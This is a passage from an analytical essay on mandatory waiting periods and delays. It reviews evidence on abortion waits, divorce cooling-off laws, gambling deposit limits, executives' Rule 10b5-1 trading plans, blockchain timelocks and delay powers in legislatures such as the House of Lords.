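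Births rose by 1.5 percent under two-trip laws. There were about 13.7 abortions and 64.5 births a year for every 1,000 women of childbearing age, so an 8.9 percent fall in abortions means about 1.2 fewer per 1,000. If a birth had replaced each of those abortions, births would have risen by 1.9 percent. Myers concludes that births replaced roughly three-quarters of them. Miscarriages, better contraception and self-induced abortions could account for the rest.

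Most of these women therefore continued their pregnancies, but the counselling may have changed their minds. A conversation in a clinic could be more persuasive than a recorded message, which would give two-trip laws a larger effect even if the journey deterred nobody. Myers tested this by comparing counties at different distances from a clinic. Among women under 30, two-trip laws raised births by 2.3 percent in the quarter of counties nearest to a provider and by 7.8 percent in the quarter farthest away. A second journey becomes more expensive with distance, but counselling should not become more persuasive. Women in remote counties may also have had more doubts about abortion to begin with, but then one-trip laws should have had a larger effect there too, and they did not.

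Two-trip laws also had a larger effect in poorer counties, raising births among young women by 1.6 percent in the least poor counties and 4.5 percent in the poorest. Myers argues that cooling off would produce the opposite pattern, because women who reconsider are more likely to keep a pregnancy when they can afford a child. This argument is weaker than the one about distance because it relies on a guess about what women would decide if they thought longer. The 2.3 percent rise in births in the nearest counties could also partly reflect women changing their minds, although even a short second trip can cost someone a day's pay.

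### Evidence from single states

*New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (Lindo and Pineda-Torres, 2019) examines a Tennessee law of May 2015 that required in-person counselling at least 48 hours before an abortion. The share of Tennessee residents' abortions that took place in the second trimester rose from 6.6 percent in the five years before the law to 9.8 percent in the three years from 2015, while it fell slightly in comparison states. Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimate that the law raised the share by 48 to 73 percent. To check whether the rise could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis as if each comparison state in turn had passed the law, and none showed so large a rise.

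The estimates suggest that the total number of abortions fell by more than a tenth, but the same check was inconclusive here because several states with no new law showed changes as large. Lindo had earlier been an expert witness in litigation over abortion regulations, including this one, but he and his coauthor did all the research for the study after that work ended.

Tennessee's two-day wait can hardly explain the rise in second-trimester abortions by itself. In Myers's national data, 29 percent of abortions took place in weeks 9 to 12, or about 1 percent a day. Tennessee did not count the counselling day, so the wait could last almost three days and push at most about 3 percent of abortions into the second trimester. In 2016, the law's first full year, the estimated rise in the second-trimester share was 4 to 5 percentage points. Many women must have waited longer than the law required,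 presumably because clinics had no free appointments or a second trip took time to arrange.

These delays can be expensive. Lindo and Pineda-Torres calculate that the extra appointment cost some women about $250 in travel, childcare and a day's lost wages. A delay of several weeks could bring the total to more than $900, because later procedures cost more and fewer clinics offer them. A woman who is short of money may be delayed further while she raises the higher price. *Complex situations*, a study of pregnant women who considered abortion but did not have one, describes a respondent it calls Tyler, who had enough money for a first-trimester abortion. By the time her job allowed her to make both visits, she still wanted the abortion but was in the second trimester and could no longer afford it.

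Mississippi had required two visits for an abortion since 1992, and several research teams studied the result. Joyce, Henshaw and colleagues (2009) review their work in *The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion*, which covers the 12 studies they could find. In the year after enforcement began, the abortion rate among Mississippi residents fell by 16 percent, compared with 5 percent in South Carolina and 3 percent in Georgia. After allowing for women who probably went to Louisiana, the researchers estimated that the law reduced the rate by about 10 percent. The number of abortions performed in Mississippi was 22 percent lower than expected, partly because residents went to other states and women from elsewhere stopped coming, so counting only those abortions would make the law's effect look much larger.

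One of the Mississippi studies compared women in the state whose nearest clinic was in Mississippi with those who lived closer to one in Tennessee or Alabama, where they could avoid the wait. The share of abortions in the second trimester rose by 45 percent among women whose nearest clinic was in Mississippi, relative to the others. South Carolina introduced a wait of only one hour, which a woman could complete in a single visit, and it had no effect on when teenagers had abortions or on how many left the state for one.

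In April 2015, Arkansas lengthened its waiting period for abortion from 24 to 48 hours and required women to attend counselling in person. Altındağ and Joyce (2022), in *Another Day, Another Visit*, looked for a sudden break in monthly records at that date and found that the abortion rate fell by 17 percent. It fell most among unmarried adults who already had children, who were likely to have the most trouble arranging the two visits this required. Some of the immediate drop could be abortions delayed into later months, and the state has no records of residents who went to other states. However, national data show little change in the number who did, and most neighbouring states also required two visits.

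| Law | Change in share of abortions in the second trimester | Change in abortion rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-trip laws, all states (Myers) | About +3% in the first full year | No substantial lasting fall |
| Two-trip laws, all states (Myers) | +19% | −9% |
| Mississippi, two trips (Joyce and colleagues) | +45% for women nearest an in-state clinic | About −10% |
| Tennessee, two trips (Lindo and Pineda-Torres) | +48% to +73% | Probably a fall, but could be chance |
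| Arkansas, from one trip to two (Altındağ and Joyce) | Not estimated | −17% |

### How certain patients are

In 2012 Utah became the first state to require a 72-hour wait before an abortion, and it also required two visits. *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?* (Roberts, Belusa and Turok, 2017) reports a survey of 500 women at the first visit, with a follow-up by telephone three weeks later. About three-quarters said the wait had not changed how certain they were about their decision, and most of the others had become more certain.

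According to the research group ANSIRH, only 8 percent of the women were highly conflicted about the decision at the first visit. Eventually, 86 percent had the abortion and 8 percent changed their minds. Most of those who changed their minds had been conflicted from the start. Among women who had not been conflicted, all but 2 percent had the abortion.

We can't conclude that changed minds explain the 9 percent fall that Myers found, even though a similar share of the Utah women, 8 percent, changed their minds. Some of them would have done so without a 72-hour wait, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. It also left out anyone who never managed the first visit. The survey does show that a wait could help the small group who arrive with serious doubts.

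A clinic can identify patients who are unsure without making everyone wait. *Dimensions of decision difficulty in women's decision-making about abortion*, a Dutch study, cites research in which 25 to 35 percent of patients had at least some difficulty deciding. Dutch clinics routinely check whether a woman is certain, and they do not perform the abortion while she hesitates. In effect, this delays only the patients who need more time. It depends on staff noticing doubts that a patient may prefer to hide, but a fixed wait doesn't reveal those doubts either.

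### The dispute over abortion waits

Supporters of mandatory waiting periods for abortion argue that the procedure is irreversible and that a woman should have time to consider what she has learned about her pregnancy and the alternatives. In 1992 the US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait, reasoning that it helped to ensure a well-considered decision. A federal appeals court upheld Tennessee's wait in 2021, and Judge Thapar wrote that before a big decision "it is often wise to take time to reflect".

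The appeals court also noted, in a passage quoted by the anti-abortion group Live Action, that no witness could name a woman whom the wait had pushed past the legal limit for an abortion. That is a fair criticism of the testimony, but clinic staff are unlikely to know about women who never came back or never came at all. Researchers can use state totals to estimate how many such women there were without identifying them.

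Klick (2006), in *Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortions and Female Mental Health*, linked laws requiring a wait before an abortion to a 10 to 30 percent fall in women's suicide rates, and suggested that waiting leads to a more reasoned decision and less regret. Joyce and colleagues, who review the study, find this implausible. The analysis covered women aged 25 to 64, many of them too old to become pregnant, and left out those aged 18 to 24, who have the most abortions. A drop of nearly a third should also have been visible in a simple graph of suicide rates, but Klick did not provide one.

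Opponents reply that doctors must obtain informed consent anyway, and that most women have made up their minds before they call a clinic. The trial judge had struck down Tennessee's wait as unconstitutional in a ruling reproduced in *Slatery v. BRWC* (2021). Myers quotes the judge's view that it was "highly insulting and paternalistic" to suggest that women were too emotional to decide without a delay. In 1979, researchers interviewed more than 300 patients subject to an earlier Tennessee law, and 77 percent could not name any benefit of waiting.

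The World Health Organization recommends against mandatory waits for abortion, partly because of the evidence and partly on the principle that they demean women as decision-makers. *The impact of mandatory waiting periods on abortion-related outcomes* (de Londras, Cleeve and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence for its guideline. All 34 studies in the review came from the United States, where long distances and high prices make a second visit unusually hard. Six studies suggested that waits lead some women to continue their pregnancies, while seven found no general change in abortions, unintended pregnancies or births. This disagreement is unsurprising if some studies group laws that require one trip with laws that require two.

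France dropped its seven-day reflection period for abortion in 2016, and Spain and the Netherlands ended theirs in 2023. When Ireland began allowing abortion on request in early pregnancy in 2019, its law required a three-day wait. In *Abortion policy implementation in Ireland*, all but one of the general practitioners interviewed wanted the wait abolished or made optional, though several thought it helped some patients. One called the delay "actually a good thing" but "a disaster" when a woman was close to the twelve-week limit.

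### Sterilisation and assisted dying

Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for a sterilisation only if the patient signed a consent form at least 30 days earlier. The federal government adopted the rule in the late 1970s after doctors had sterilised poor women, many of them Black, Latina or Native American, without real consent. Some had received the form during labour. The wait therefore protected patients from other people's pressure more than from their own passing moods. A woman who signed under pressure in the delivery room would have weeks to talk to someone else and refuse.

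Medicaid's 30-day wait for sterilization now also stops women who asked for the operation themselves. The easiest time for it is just after a birth, while the mother is still in hospital. If she signs the consent form two weeks before her due date and gives birth on time, Medicaid will not pay for the operation during that stay. She has to come back later with a newborn to look after, and she may become pregnant again first. There is an exception for premature births, but she must still have signed at least 30 days before her due date. Women with private insurance face no such federal rule. Abolishing the wait would remove a safeguard adopted because women had been pressured into sterilization, so a better reform might keep that protection but let a patient go ahead if she documented her request earlier in pregnancy.

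Delay does the most harm to people who are dying. Oregon's assisted dying law originally made every patient wait 15 days between two spoken requests, and some patients died or lost the capacity to decide before the wait ended. Since 2020, Oregon doctors have been able to waive the wait for patients who are likely to die during it. California cut its wait from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022. In 2021, Canada abolished its ten-day wait for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, and let them arrange in advance to receive an assisted death even if they lost the capacity to give final consent. For people who are not near death, Canada requires at least 90 days for assessment.

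In the earlier model of when delay is worthwhile, c stood for the harm of delaying a sound decision. Urgency raises c because the patient may lose the option altogether, and travel raises it because she spends money and misses work. A wait also does less good when patients' decisions are settled, because fewer of them are making a mistake that it could prevent. Suppose one patient in ten is about to make a mistake, and a wait would stop 60 percent of those mistakes. The wait is worthwhile only if each mistake does more than fifteen times as much harm as the wait does to a patient who was right. A day's reflection at home might pass that test for some procedures, but a second trip across the state is much less likely to.

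### Withdrawn and postponed divorces

Most couples can wait a month for a divorce without losing the chance to get one, and those who call it off can file again. A divorce wait is therefore less likely than an abortion wait to block a decision permanently. But the delay also makes divorce statistics harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 couples a month get divorced, and a new law makes them all wait three months. Even if nobody reconsiders, no divorces go through in the first three months, so the annual total falls from 12,000 to 9,000 in the first year and returns to 12,000 in the next. Much of a drop just after the law takes effect may therefore come from postponed divorces.

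South Korean courts voluntarily began introducing waiting periods for divorce by mutual consent in 2004, and a national law followed. Couples who have a minor child or are expecting a child now wait three months, and others wait one month, according to *Divorce In Korea*, a guide by the travel company Creatrip. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee 2013) used differences in when local courts adopted the wait to study its effect, and found that it significantly reduced the divorce rate. Because the courts chose when to adopt it, early adopters may have differed from the others, but the staggered dates rule out a nationwide change as the whole explanation.

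*Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015) examined the separate steps of divorce and found that the wait had no effect on the number of couples who filed, but more of them cancelled and fewer divorces became final. The fall in divorces therefore came from couples who filed and then stopped, not from couples discouraged from filing. Cooling off should produce such reversals, but the abortion studies mostly failed to find them. An earlier draft, *Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010), treated the reversals as a sign that couples had expected their feelings at the time of filing to last.

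A withdrawn divorce petition is stronger evidence of a changed mind than an abortion that didn't take place, but it isn't conclusive. In Korea both spouses have to return after the wait to confirm that they want the divorce, so one reluctant spouse can stop it, and some couples may just fail to turn up. Others may have filed only as a threat. Researchers could settle much of this by following the couples who cancelled for several years. If most were still married, the wait would have done more than postpone their divorces.

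Since January 2021, Article 1077 of China's Civil Code has imposed a 30-day wait on couples who agree to divorce and register with the civil authorities instead of going to court. Either spouse can withdraw the application during the 30 days. Both must then appear in person within another 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses, so the law combines a waiting period with a confirmation rule. Zhang and Zhang, in *The divorce cooling-off period in China*, conclude that the law has reduced registered divorces, which had become easy to obtain on impulse.

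The official totals are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they first appear. Registered divorces fell from about 3.7 million in 2020 to 2.1 million in 2021, according to China's Ministry of Civil Affairs. A one-month delay alone would have removed only about a twelfth of the first year's divorces, so most of the fall must have another cause. Some couples had probably hurried to divorce before the law took effect, and fewer Chinese people were marrying. Registered divorces then recovered to about 2.6 million in 2023. Meanwhile, divorces through the courts, where the wait does not apply, rose from about 600,000 in 2020 to a million. Some couples who would otherwise have registered a divorce in 2021 evidently did so later or went through the courts.

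A wait can be dangerous in a violent marriage, where one spouse may need to leave quickly and a few calm weeks do not mean the violence is over. Korea lets people request an exemption on grounds such as domestic violence by submitting a statement of their reasons, but this helps only those who dare to accuse a spouse they may still be living with. China's registration procedure has no such exemption, and a violent husband who has agreed to a divorce can end the process by withdrawing within the 30-day waiting period. His wife can sue for divorce without a cooling-off period, but she must persuade a court.

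Long waits also harm people who have no doubts and face no violence. Some American states have required couples to wait years to divorce, and *Can't Wait Any Longer?* (Wong, 2021) examines how remarriage changed when states shortened those periods. Where the wait fell to a year and a half or less, remarriage became more common among older people and less common among younger ones. Wong accepts that a long wait may preserve some marriages. However, remarriage can be the main way for an older woman left poor by divorce to recover, and each extra year of waiting makes it less likely.

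## Delays that people and companies accept on their own limits

The laws on guns, abortion and divorce make people wait whether or not they want protection from themselves. Self-imposed delays are rarer, as Elster observed, but three kinds are common enough to study. Online gamblers cap their deposits, executives commit to selling shares on a schedule, and the people who run some blockchain software give up the power to change it immediately. All of them choose their limits but can loosen them only after a wait, although regulators set the length of the wait for gamblers and executives.

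### How a deposit limit works

A deposit limit caps how much a gambler can pay into an online account in a day, a week or a month. British operators must invite every new customer to set one, and the customer chooses the amount. Under the current rules, printed in the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*, a lower limit takes effect immediately. To raise the limit, the customer must ask, wait at least 24 hours, and then confirm the request.

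Suppose a customer with a limit of £100 a week reaches it at ten on Saturday night and asks to raise it to £300. The limit stays at £100 until at least ten on Sunday night, and after that it rises only if she confirms the request. If she decides on Sunday morning to cut it to £50, the cut applies at once. The rule therefore delays only increases, and a customer who does nothing keeps the lower limit.

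Customers had avoided the wait for a higher deposit limit by adding a new limit with a different duration. The Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* closed this gap. Since 31 October 2025, operators have had to treat removing a limit, or adding one that would let a customer deposit more, as an increase. The strictest existing limit applies during the wait.

Another weakness was how operators counted deposits. Under a "net" limit, withdrawals make room for new deposits, so a customer with a £200 limit who pays in £100 and takes out £50 can pay in another £150 without any wait. Under a "gross" limit, which ignores withdrawals, she could pay in only another £100. Since 30 September 2026, operators have had to offer gross limits at least as prominently as other kinds.

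Some respondents to the consultation wanted a wait longer than 24 hours. The Gambling Commission replied that a much longer one might lead customers to avoid setting limits or to remove them. Any voluntary delay faces this trade-off, because people can refuse a rule that looks too strict. But for someone who gambles every evening, a 24-hour wait ends just when the craving may well be back, and they can then give in immediately.

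### What the account records show

Few gamblers choose to set a limit. *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use* (Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury, 2021) examined a year of records for 39,853 customers of six Australian betting sites and found that 15.8 percent had used a deposit limit. Many of those who later changed their limit raised or removed it. *Setting limits on expectations* (Heirene and Wohl, 2025) describes a more recent study of about 25,000 customers, of whom only 8.5 percent had an active limit in January 2024. Surveys give higher figures, but people who answer them tend to use these tools more than people who don't. In the Gambling Commission's *Exploring consumer journeys using deposit limits* (2025), 25 percent of 1,019 British gamblers said they had used a financial limit at some time.

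The most detailed figures on customers loosening their gambling limits come from a randomised trial. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed 4,328 new customers of a Finnish operator for 90 days. Nearly all of their play was on slot games. The trial randomised whether and when each customer was prompted to set a deposit limit. In every group, lowering a limit took effect at once, while raising or removing it took effect seven days later.

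| When the site suggested a limit | Customers who set one | Limit-setters who reached it | Limit-setters who raised or removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 74% | 41% |
| At registration | 45% | 47% | 31% |
| Before the first deposit | 39% | 53% | 29% |
| After the first deposit | 22% | 61% | 39% |

Across all groups, 399 of the 1,225 people who set a limit raised or removed it within three months, despite the seven-day wait. Only 74 people did nothing but lower theirs. The site's design may have contributed to the increases and removals, because customers who hit their limit saw a message with a link for changing it. They could start the seven-day wait with one click when they most wanted to keep playing.

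These figures leave out people who asked for a higher limit and then dropped the request, so we can't use them to estimate s, the share of mistaken wishes that lapse during a wait. We also can't tell from the trial whether seven days works better than one, because every customer faced the same wait. An operator could find out easily by randomly assigning customers waits of one, seven or thirty days and counting the requests they abandon.

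The trial also gives a little evidence on the British regulator's worry that long waits discourage people from setting limits. Nearly half of customers accepted a limit at registration even though loosening it would take a week. However, they saw only a question about how much they were prepared to spend, so many of them probably didn't know about the wait.

### Self-selection and other operators

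Comparing people who set limits with people who don't can badly mislead us about whether limits work. In Ivanova and colleagues' data, among customers who never saw a prompt and lost money overall, those who set a limit and kept it lost nearly three times as much as those who set none. Among customers who saw the prompt at registration, those who set a limit and kept it lost about a third less than those who set none. The limits worked the same way in both groups, but different kinds of people set them. Without a prompt, customers look for the tool when their gambling already worries them, whereas a prompt at registration also attracts cautious people who would never have lost much.

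Random assignment avoids this problem, and in the trial, losses did not differ significantly between customers who saw a prompt and those who did not, even among the most active tenth. But the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The prompts raised the share of customers with a limit from 6.5 to about 35 percent. If limits cut the losses of those extra customers by a fifth, average losses would fall by only about 6 percent, which is hard to detect when a few people lose far more than everyone else. Limits also had little chance to reduce losses for the half of customers who gambled on three days or fewer.

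Users are fairly positive about deposit limits. Of the 190 who had used them in the British survey, 75 percent told the Gambling Commission that limits had stopped them from making impulsive deposits, though 30 percent thought limits had little impact on what they spent. *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, an interview study, includes both views. One gambler in treatment found that a limit kept him from chasing his losses. Another had repeatedly set limits and then raised them, explaining that "you've just got to sit out three weeks".

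One operator's records also don't cover what customers do elsewhere. Someone who reaches a limit on one site can open an account on another, so a fall in her losses at the first site may not mean she is gambling less. Heirene and Wohl cite surveys on mandatory limits in Norway, in which between 16 and 18 percent of higher-risk players reported turning to other companies after reaching the limit. That share is modest, but it was larger than the share among lower-risk players, who had less need of the limit.

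### Ending a self-exclusion

Self-exclusion is a stronger tool, in which a gambler asks an operator to refuse all her bets. In Britain it lasts at least six months, and she can't cancel it early. After that, the exclusion continues until she asks to gamble again, and she then has to wait one more day. The self-binding is therefore hard during the fixed period and soft afterwards. The fixed period provides most of the protection, and the extra day guards against a return on impulse. Britain's national scheme, GAMSTOP, covers every licensed online operator, so a gambler can't switch to a competitor, as she can with a deposit limit.

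Heavier gamblers are more likely to choose the stronger tool. In Heirene and colleagues' records, the quarter of customers who placed the most bets a day made up 31 percent of those with deposit limits but 71 percent of those who excluded themselves for five years or more. Only about 0.6 percent of customers excluded themselves for that long. In the grocery experiments described earlier, by contrast, people who accepted a commitment tended to need it less. Gamblers who have lost a lot of money presumably find it easier to recognise that they need help.

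### Executives' share-trading plans

Executives often own many shares in their company and know things about it that other investors don't, so almost any sale they make can look like insider trading. Rule 10b5-1, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, gives them a defence. While she has no important secret information, an executive gives a broker a plan that fixes how many shares to sell, when, and at what price. If she later learns bad news, the sales can still go ahead because she decided on them before she knew.

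The rule originally required no wait between adopting a plan and selling. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) examined 20,595 plans from 2016 to 2020, through which executives sold $105 billion of shares. About 14 percent of plans began selling within 30 days and 39 percent within 60, and a few began on the day of adoption. The paper also compared each stock's performance with that of others in its industry over the six months after the first sale.

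| Wait before the first sale | Later return relative to the industry |
|---|---|
| Under 30 days | −2.5% |
| 30 to 60 days | −1.5% |
| Over 60 days | No sign of losses avoided |

The executives who sold quickly avoided losses on average, which suggests that some knew of bad news when they adopted their plans. Their trades were also about 50 percent larger than those of executives who waited more than six months. Larcker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove any particular trade was improper. Their data cover only restricted shares, which executives must report separately. Executives also chose their own waits, and those who waited longer may have had nothing to hide, so a compulsory wait might not make everyone else's sales look like theirs.

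This kind of wait works by outlasting a piece of information, so nobody has to calm down. An executive who knows in March that the quarter has gone badly can't profit from the secret in June, because the company has published its results and the share price has already fallen. Company reporting dates indicate roughly how long the delay must be, which is much harder to judge when the delay has to outlast a craving.

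### The waits since 2023

The SEC amended the rule in December 2022, and the waits took effect in February 2023. The text is in the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*. A director or officer who adopts a plan can't trade under it until the later of

- 90 days after adopting the plan, or
- two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter in which she adopted it.

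The wait is at most 120 days. Other insiders, except the company itself, wait 30 days. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as ending the old plan and adopting a new one, so the wait starts again.

Suppose a finance director adopts a plan on 2 January. The 90 days end on 2 April. If the company reports its results for January to March on 20 April, she has to wait until two business days after that. If it doesn't report until 5 May, the 120-day cap lets her start selling on 2 May, three days before other investors see the results.

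A director who ignores the wait commits no offence by that alone, but she loses the defence against insider trading accusations that made the plan attractive. The delay is thus a condition that the state attaches to a voluntary form of self-binding. Some executives had accepted a delay before one was required. Larcker and colleagues found clusters of plans that began trading exactly 14 or 30 days after adoption, apparently because of company policies or personal rules.

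The SEC first proposed a 120-day cooling-off period. Law firms and trade associations objected that even 90 days was too long, and the American Bar Association warned that executives with a sudden need for cash would sell outside plans instead. Based on Larcker and colleagues' evidence, 90 days is long enough to eliminate most of the suspicious pattern, except in plans for a single sale, which avoided losses however long the executive waited. The SEC now limits executives to one single-sale plan a year.

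### Trading after the change

Executives mostly obey the new waiting period. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) examined 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales whose filings gave the plan's adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 to 1.7 percent. Many of the sales moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption, just beyond the minimum.

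It is less clear whether the reform reduced executives' profits from inside knowledge. Kim and colleagues find that share prices held up better following plan sales after the reform than before it, by 1.9 percentage points over 30 days and 6.3 points over 180 days. Executives were also less likely to sell under a plan shortly before disappointing earnings. But Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, matched 158,000 sales to the dates of the underlying plans and found that executives' abnormal returns did not decline. They suggest that some executives had already policed themselves before the reform, and that others shifted their trading to just within the new rule's limits.

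The 6.3-point improvement seems too large for the wait to explain. The rule delayed about 29 percent of plan sales. For that alone to produce the change, each of those sales would previously have had to avoid a loss of more than 20 percent. Larcker and colleagues found an average of 2.5 percent even for the shortest waits. Other things changed at about the same time. Share prices fell for most of 2022 and then rose, although Kim and colleagues still find better returns when they leave out the falling market. In March 2023 the Justice Department announced its first criminal case over trades made under such a plan. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, add that law firms had been urging companies since 2020 to tighten their own trading policies, which often go further than the law. The wait may have contributed to better behaviour, but we can't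 tell from these studies how much.

Executives can also avoid the wait by selling outside a plan. Those who sold soon after adopting a plan before the reform later cut their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than others did. They didn't make noticeably more sales outside plans, but Kim and colleagues still find signs that executives timed those sales well.

A director has to wait before she starts selling under a trading plan or changes it, but she can cancel the plan at any time. Like the gambler's delay, hers doesn't apply to stopping, on the assumption that stopping is safe. That is usually true for a gambler, but a director who learns that good news is coming can profit by cancelling a planned sale and keeping shares that are about to rise. Kim and colleagues found 311 cancellations between June 2023 and June 2025, and on average the share price rose afterwards. Companies have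 to disclose cancellations only in their next quarterly or annual report, on average 82 days later. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), in *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, also conclude that chief executives appear to profit from selective cancellation.

Making executives wait to cancel would close the gap, but it would also force those who had honestly changed their minds to sell. Publishing cancellations immediately might be a milder remedy.

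### Timelocks in blockchain software

Many financial services on blockchains such as Ethereum consist of programs that hold users' money and follow fixed rules. Someone usually has the power to change those rules, either a company or the holders of a special token, who vote. A user who trusts today's program may therefore lose everything to tomorrow's. A timelock is a second program that reduces this risk by taking over the power to make changes. It works as follows:

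1. The people in charge submit a change, which becomes publicly visible.
2. The timelock refuses to carry it out for a fixed number of days.
3. Users read the change, and anyone who dislikes it can withdraw their money.
4. When the wait ends, someone triggers the change.

Compound, a lending service, uses a timelock that delays changes to the service by two days. If nobody triggers a change within two weeks after that wait, it expires. The designers also made instructions to shorten the delay go through the timelock, so that nobody can evade the delay by abolishing it first.

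The delay helped Compound in July 2024. Token holders voted by 682,191 to 633,636 to move 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment vault associated with a group called the Golden Boys. Opponents saw the vote as a raid on Compound's treasury. Because the transfer could not happen immediately, they had time to negotiate with the group's leader, a trader known as Humpy, who agreed to cancel it in return for a plan to share revenue with token holders. The wait let the losing side strike a bargain that would have been far harder to get once the tokens had moved, even though nobody had cooled off or learned much.

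Three years earlier, the same delay had made a mistake more expensive. In September 2021 a Compound update contained an error that paid some users far too many tokens, putting about $80 million worth at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explained that nobody could stop the payments and that any repair would take seven days, including the vote and the timelock. During the wait, a user triggered a routine function that sent the faulty program more than $60 million worth of additional tokens. The faulty update had itself gone through the whole process in public without anyone stopping it, which shows that a notice period doesn't guarantee that someone will find a mistake.

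An emergency bypass avoids such delays but creates a new risk. Beanstalk, another blockchain project, normally voted on changes for about a week, but a two-thirds majority could put a change into effect after one day. In April 2022 an attacker proposed handing over the project's funds, waited a day, and borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds to buy the votes needed for the emergency procedure. The proposal passed at once. The attacker took roughly $80 million, and users lost more than twice that amount.

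### Enforcement, visibility and evasion

| Delay | Who enforces it | Who can see an attempt to loosen the limit | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling deposit limit | The operator, under a regulator's rules | The customer and the operator | Playing elsewhere; raising the limit after each wait |
| Rule 10b5-1 plan | The broker and employer, then regulators and courts | The broker and employer at first; the public months later | Cancelling before good news; selling outside the plan |
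| Timelock | Software | Anyone, immediately | Emergency powers; harmful changes that nobody notices |

The gambling operator is the least suited to enforcing a delay, because it earns money when a customer raises her limit. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the wait and forbid shortcuts. Brokers and employers have less to gain from an early sale, and a company's lawyers may fear a scandal, but the law is mostly enforced after the sale. A timelock is the strictest of the three because nobody can waive it, whereas Coleridge could talk his hired man out of his instructions. For the same reason, Leshner could not get a repair through in less than a week in a real emergency.

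Publicity matters most when other people could lose from the change. Compound's users and voters had reason to watch because their money was at stake. A gambler's limit mainly protects her and her family, and publishing her request to raise it would be humiliating, so she has to rely on a private confirmation.

Compound and Beanstalk show that the details of an emergency power matter more than whether there is one. Compound let a small group of guardians immediately pause some functions, such as new loans, but not the token payments that went wrong. Beanstalk's emergency procedure could approve any change, including one that gave away the money. A safer design would let guardians stop any function at once but keep the full delay for restarting it, changing the code or moving funds. A mistaken pause can still hurt users who need their money that day, so the guardians' power should expire unless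 the ordinary process renews it.

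## Delay rules in legislatures and between states

Opponents of the Compound vote used a two-day wait to strike a bargain, and losing sides in parliaments use much longer waits the same way. During a delay, a group's members may calm down, but the group may also have different members when it votes again, face a new campaign, or run out of time. Most of the evidence on legislative delay concerns these last three effects.

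### What a wait does to a group

Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, give two reasons for rules about when a legislature may act. One is to mitigate "deliberative pathologies", ways a group's discussion goes wrong, as it could when people are angry after a terrorist attack. The other is to reduce agency problems, which arise when people who act for others serve themselves instead, and so don't affect a shopper who buys for herself. If party leaders slip a favour for a donor into a long bill, a wait before the vote gives other members and the public a chance to find it.

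In a letter to James Madison of 20 December 1787, Thomas Jefferson proposed making laws more stable by requiring twelve months between a bill's final drafting and the vote on it, with no change of wording in between. Two-thirds of both houses could vote to pass a bill sooner. Congress has never adopted such a rule.

Waiting can also help lawmakers learn more about a law's value before they pass it. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* treats a new law as an investment with uncertain benefits and a cost that lawmakers can't fully recover. Suppose a law costs 100 to set up and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. Passing it now yields 110 − 100 = 10 on average. If lawmakers will know its value in a year, they can wait and pass it only if it is worth 180, which yields 0.5 × (180 − 100) = 40 on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay causes a loss of more than 30. If lawmakers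 learn nothing during the year, waiting only postpones the benefits.

Opponents can gain from a delay even if they have no power to block anything. *Limited Obstruction* (Fong and Krehbiel 2018) models a leader who can pass any bill she likes but has limited time, and an opponent who can only make bills take longer. Suppose two weeks remain, each bill takes one week, and the opponent can make any bill take two. Bill A is worth 10 to the leader, B is worth 6 and C is worth 5. The opponent hates A and hardly minds the others. Without delays, the leader passes A and B. If the opponent announces that he will delay only A, she can pass either A alone, for 10, or B and C, for 11, so she drops A. But if he delays all three, she has time for only one and picks A.

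The opponent therefore does best by delaying selectively. Fong and Krehbiel built the model partly to explain why Republican senators spent weeks obstructing some bills in 2009 and 2010 but let others they opposed pass quickly. The opponent's influence depends on time being short. With three weeks left, the leader would pass A despite the delay. A delay rule makes control of the calendar more valuable, because a leader who takes up a disputed bill early can wait out the delay.

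### The House of Lords

Britain's House of Lords, an unelected chamber, can hold up most bills from the elected House of Commons for about a year. It could veto them until the Parliament Act 1911, which followed its rejection of the government's budget in 1909. The Commons could then override the Lords by passing a bill in three successive sessions, and in 1949 Parliament reduced this to two. Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) lists the current conditions:

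1. The Commons passes the bill in two successive sessions, and the Lords fails to pass it both times.
2. At least a year separates the Commons' second reading, when it first votes on the principle of the bill, in the first session from its third reading, the final vote, in the second.
3. The Lords receives the bill at least a month before the end of each session.
4. The bill stays the same, apart from updates that the passage of time requires and changes that the Lords itself made.

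In effect, the Lords can delay a bill for at least 13 months, but it can delay a money bill, which deals only with tax and spending, for just one month.

The year starts with the second reading, so the wait after the Lords refuses a bill can be much shorter than a year. In November 1998 the European Parliamentary Elections Bill died because the Lords insisted on letting voters choose among a party's candidates, a dispute recorded in the UK Parliament's list of government defeats. The government reintroduced the bill immediately, and it became law in January 1999 without the Lords' consent.

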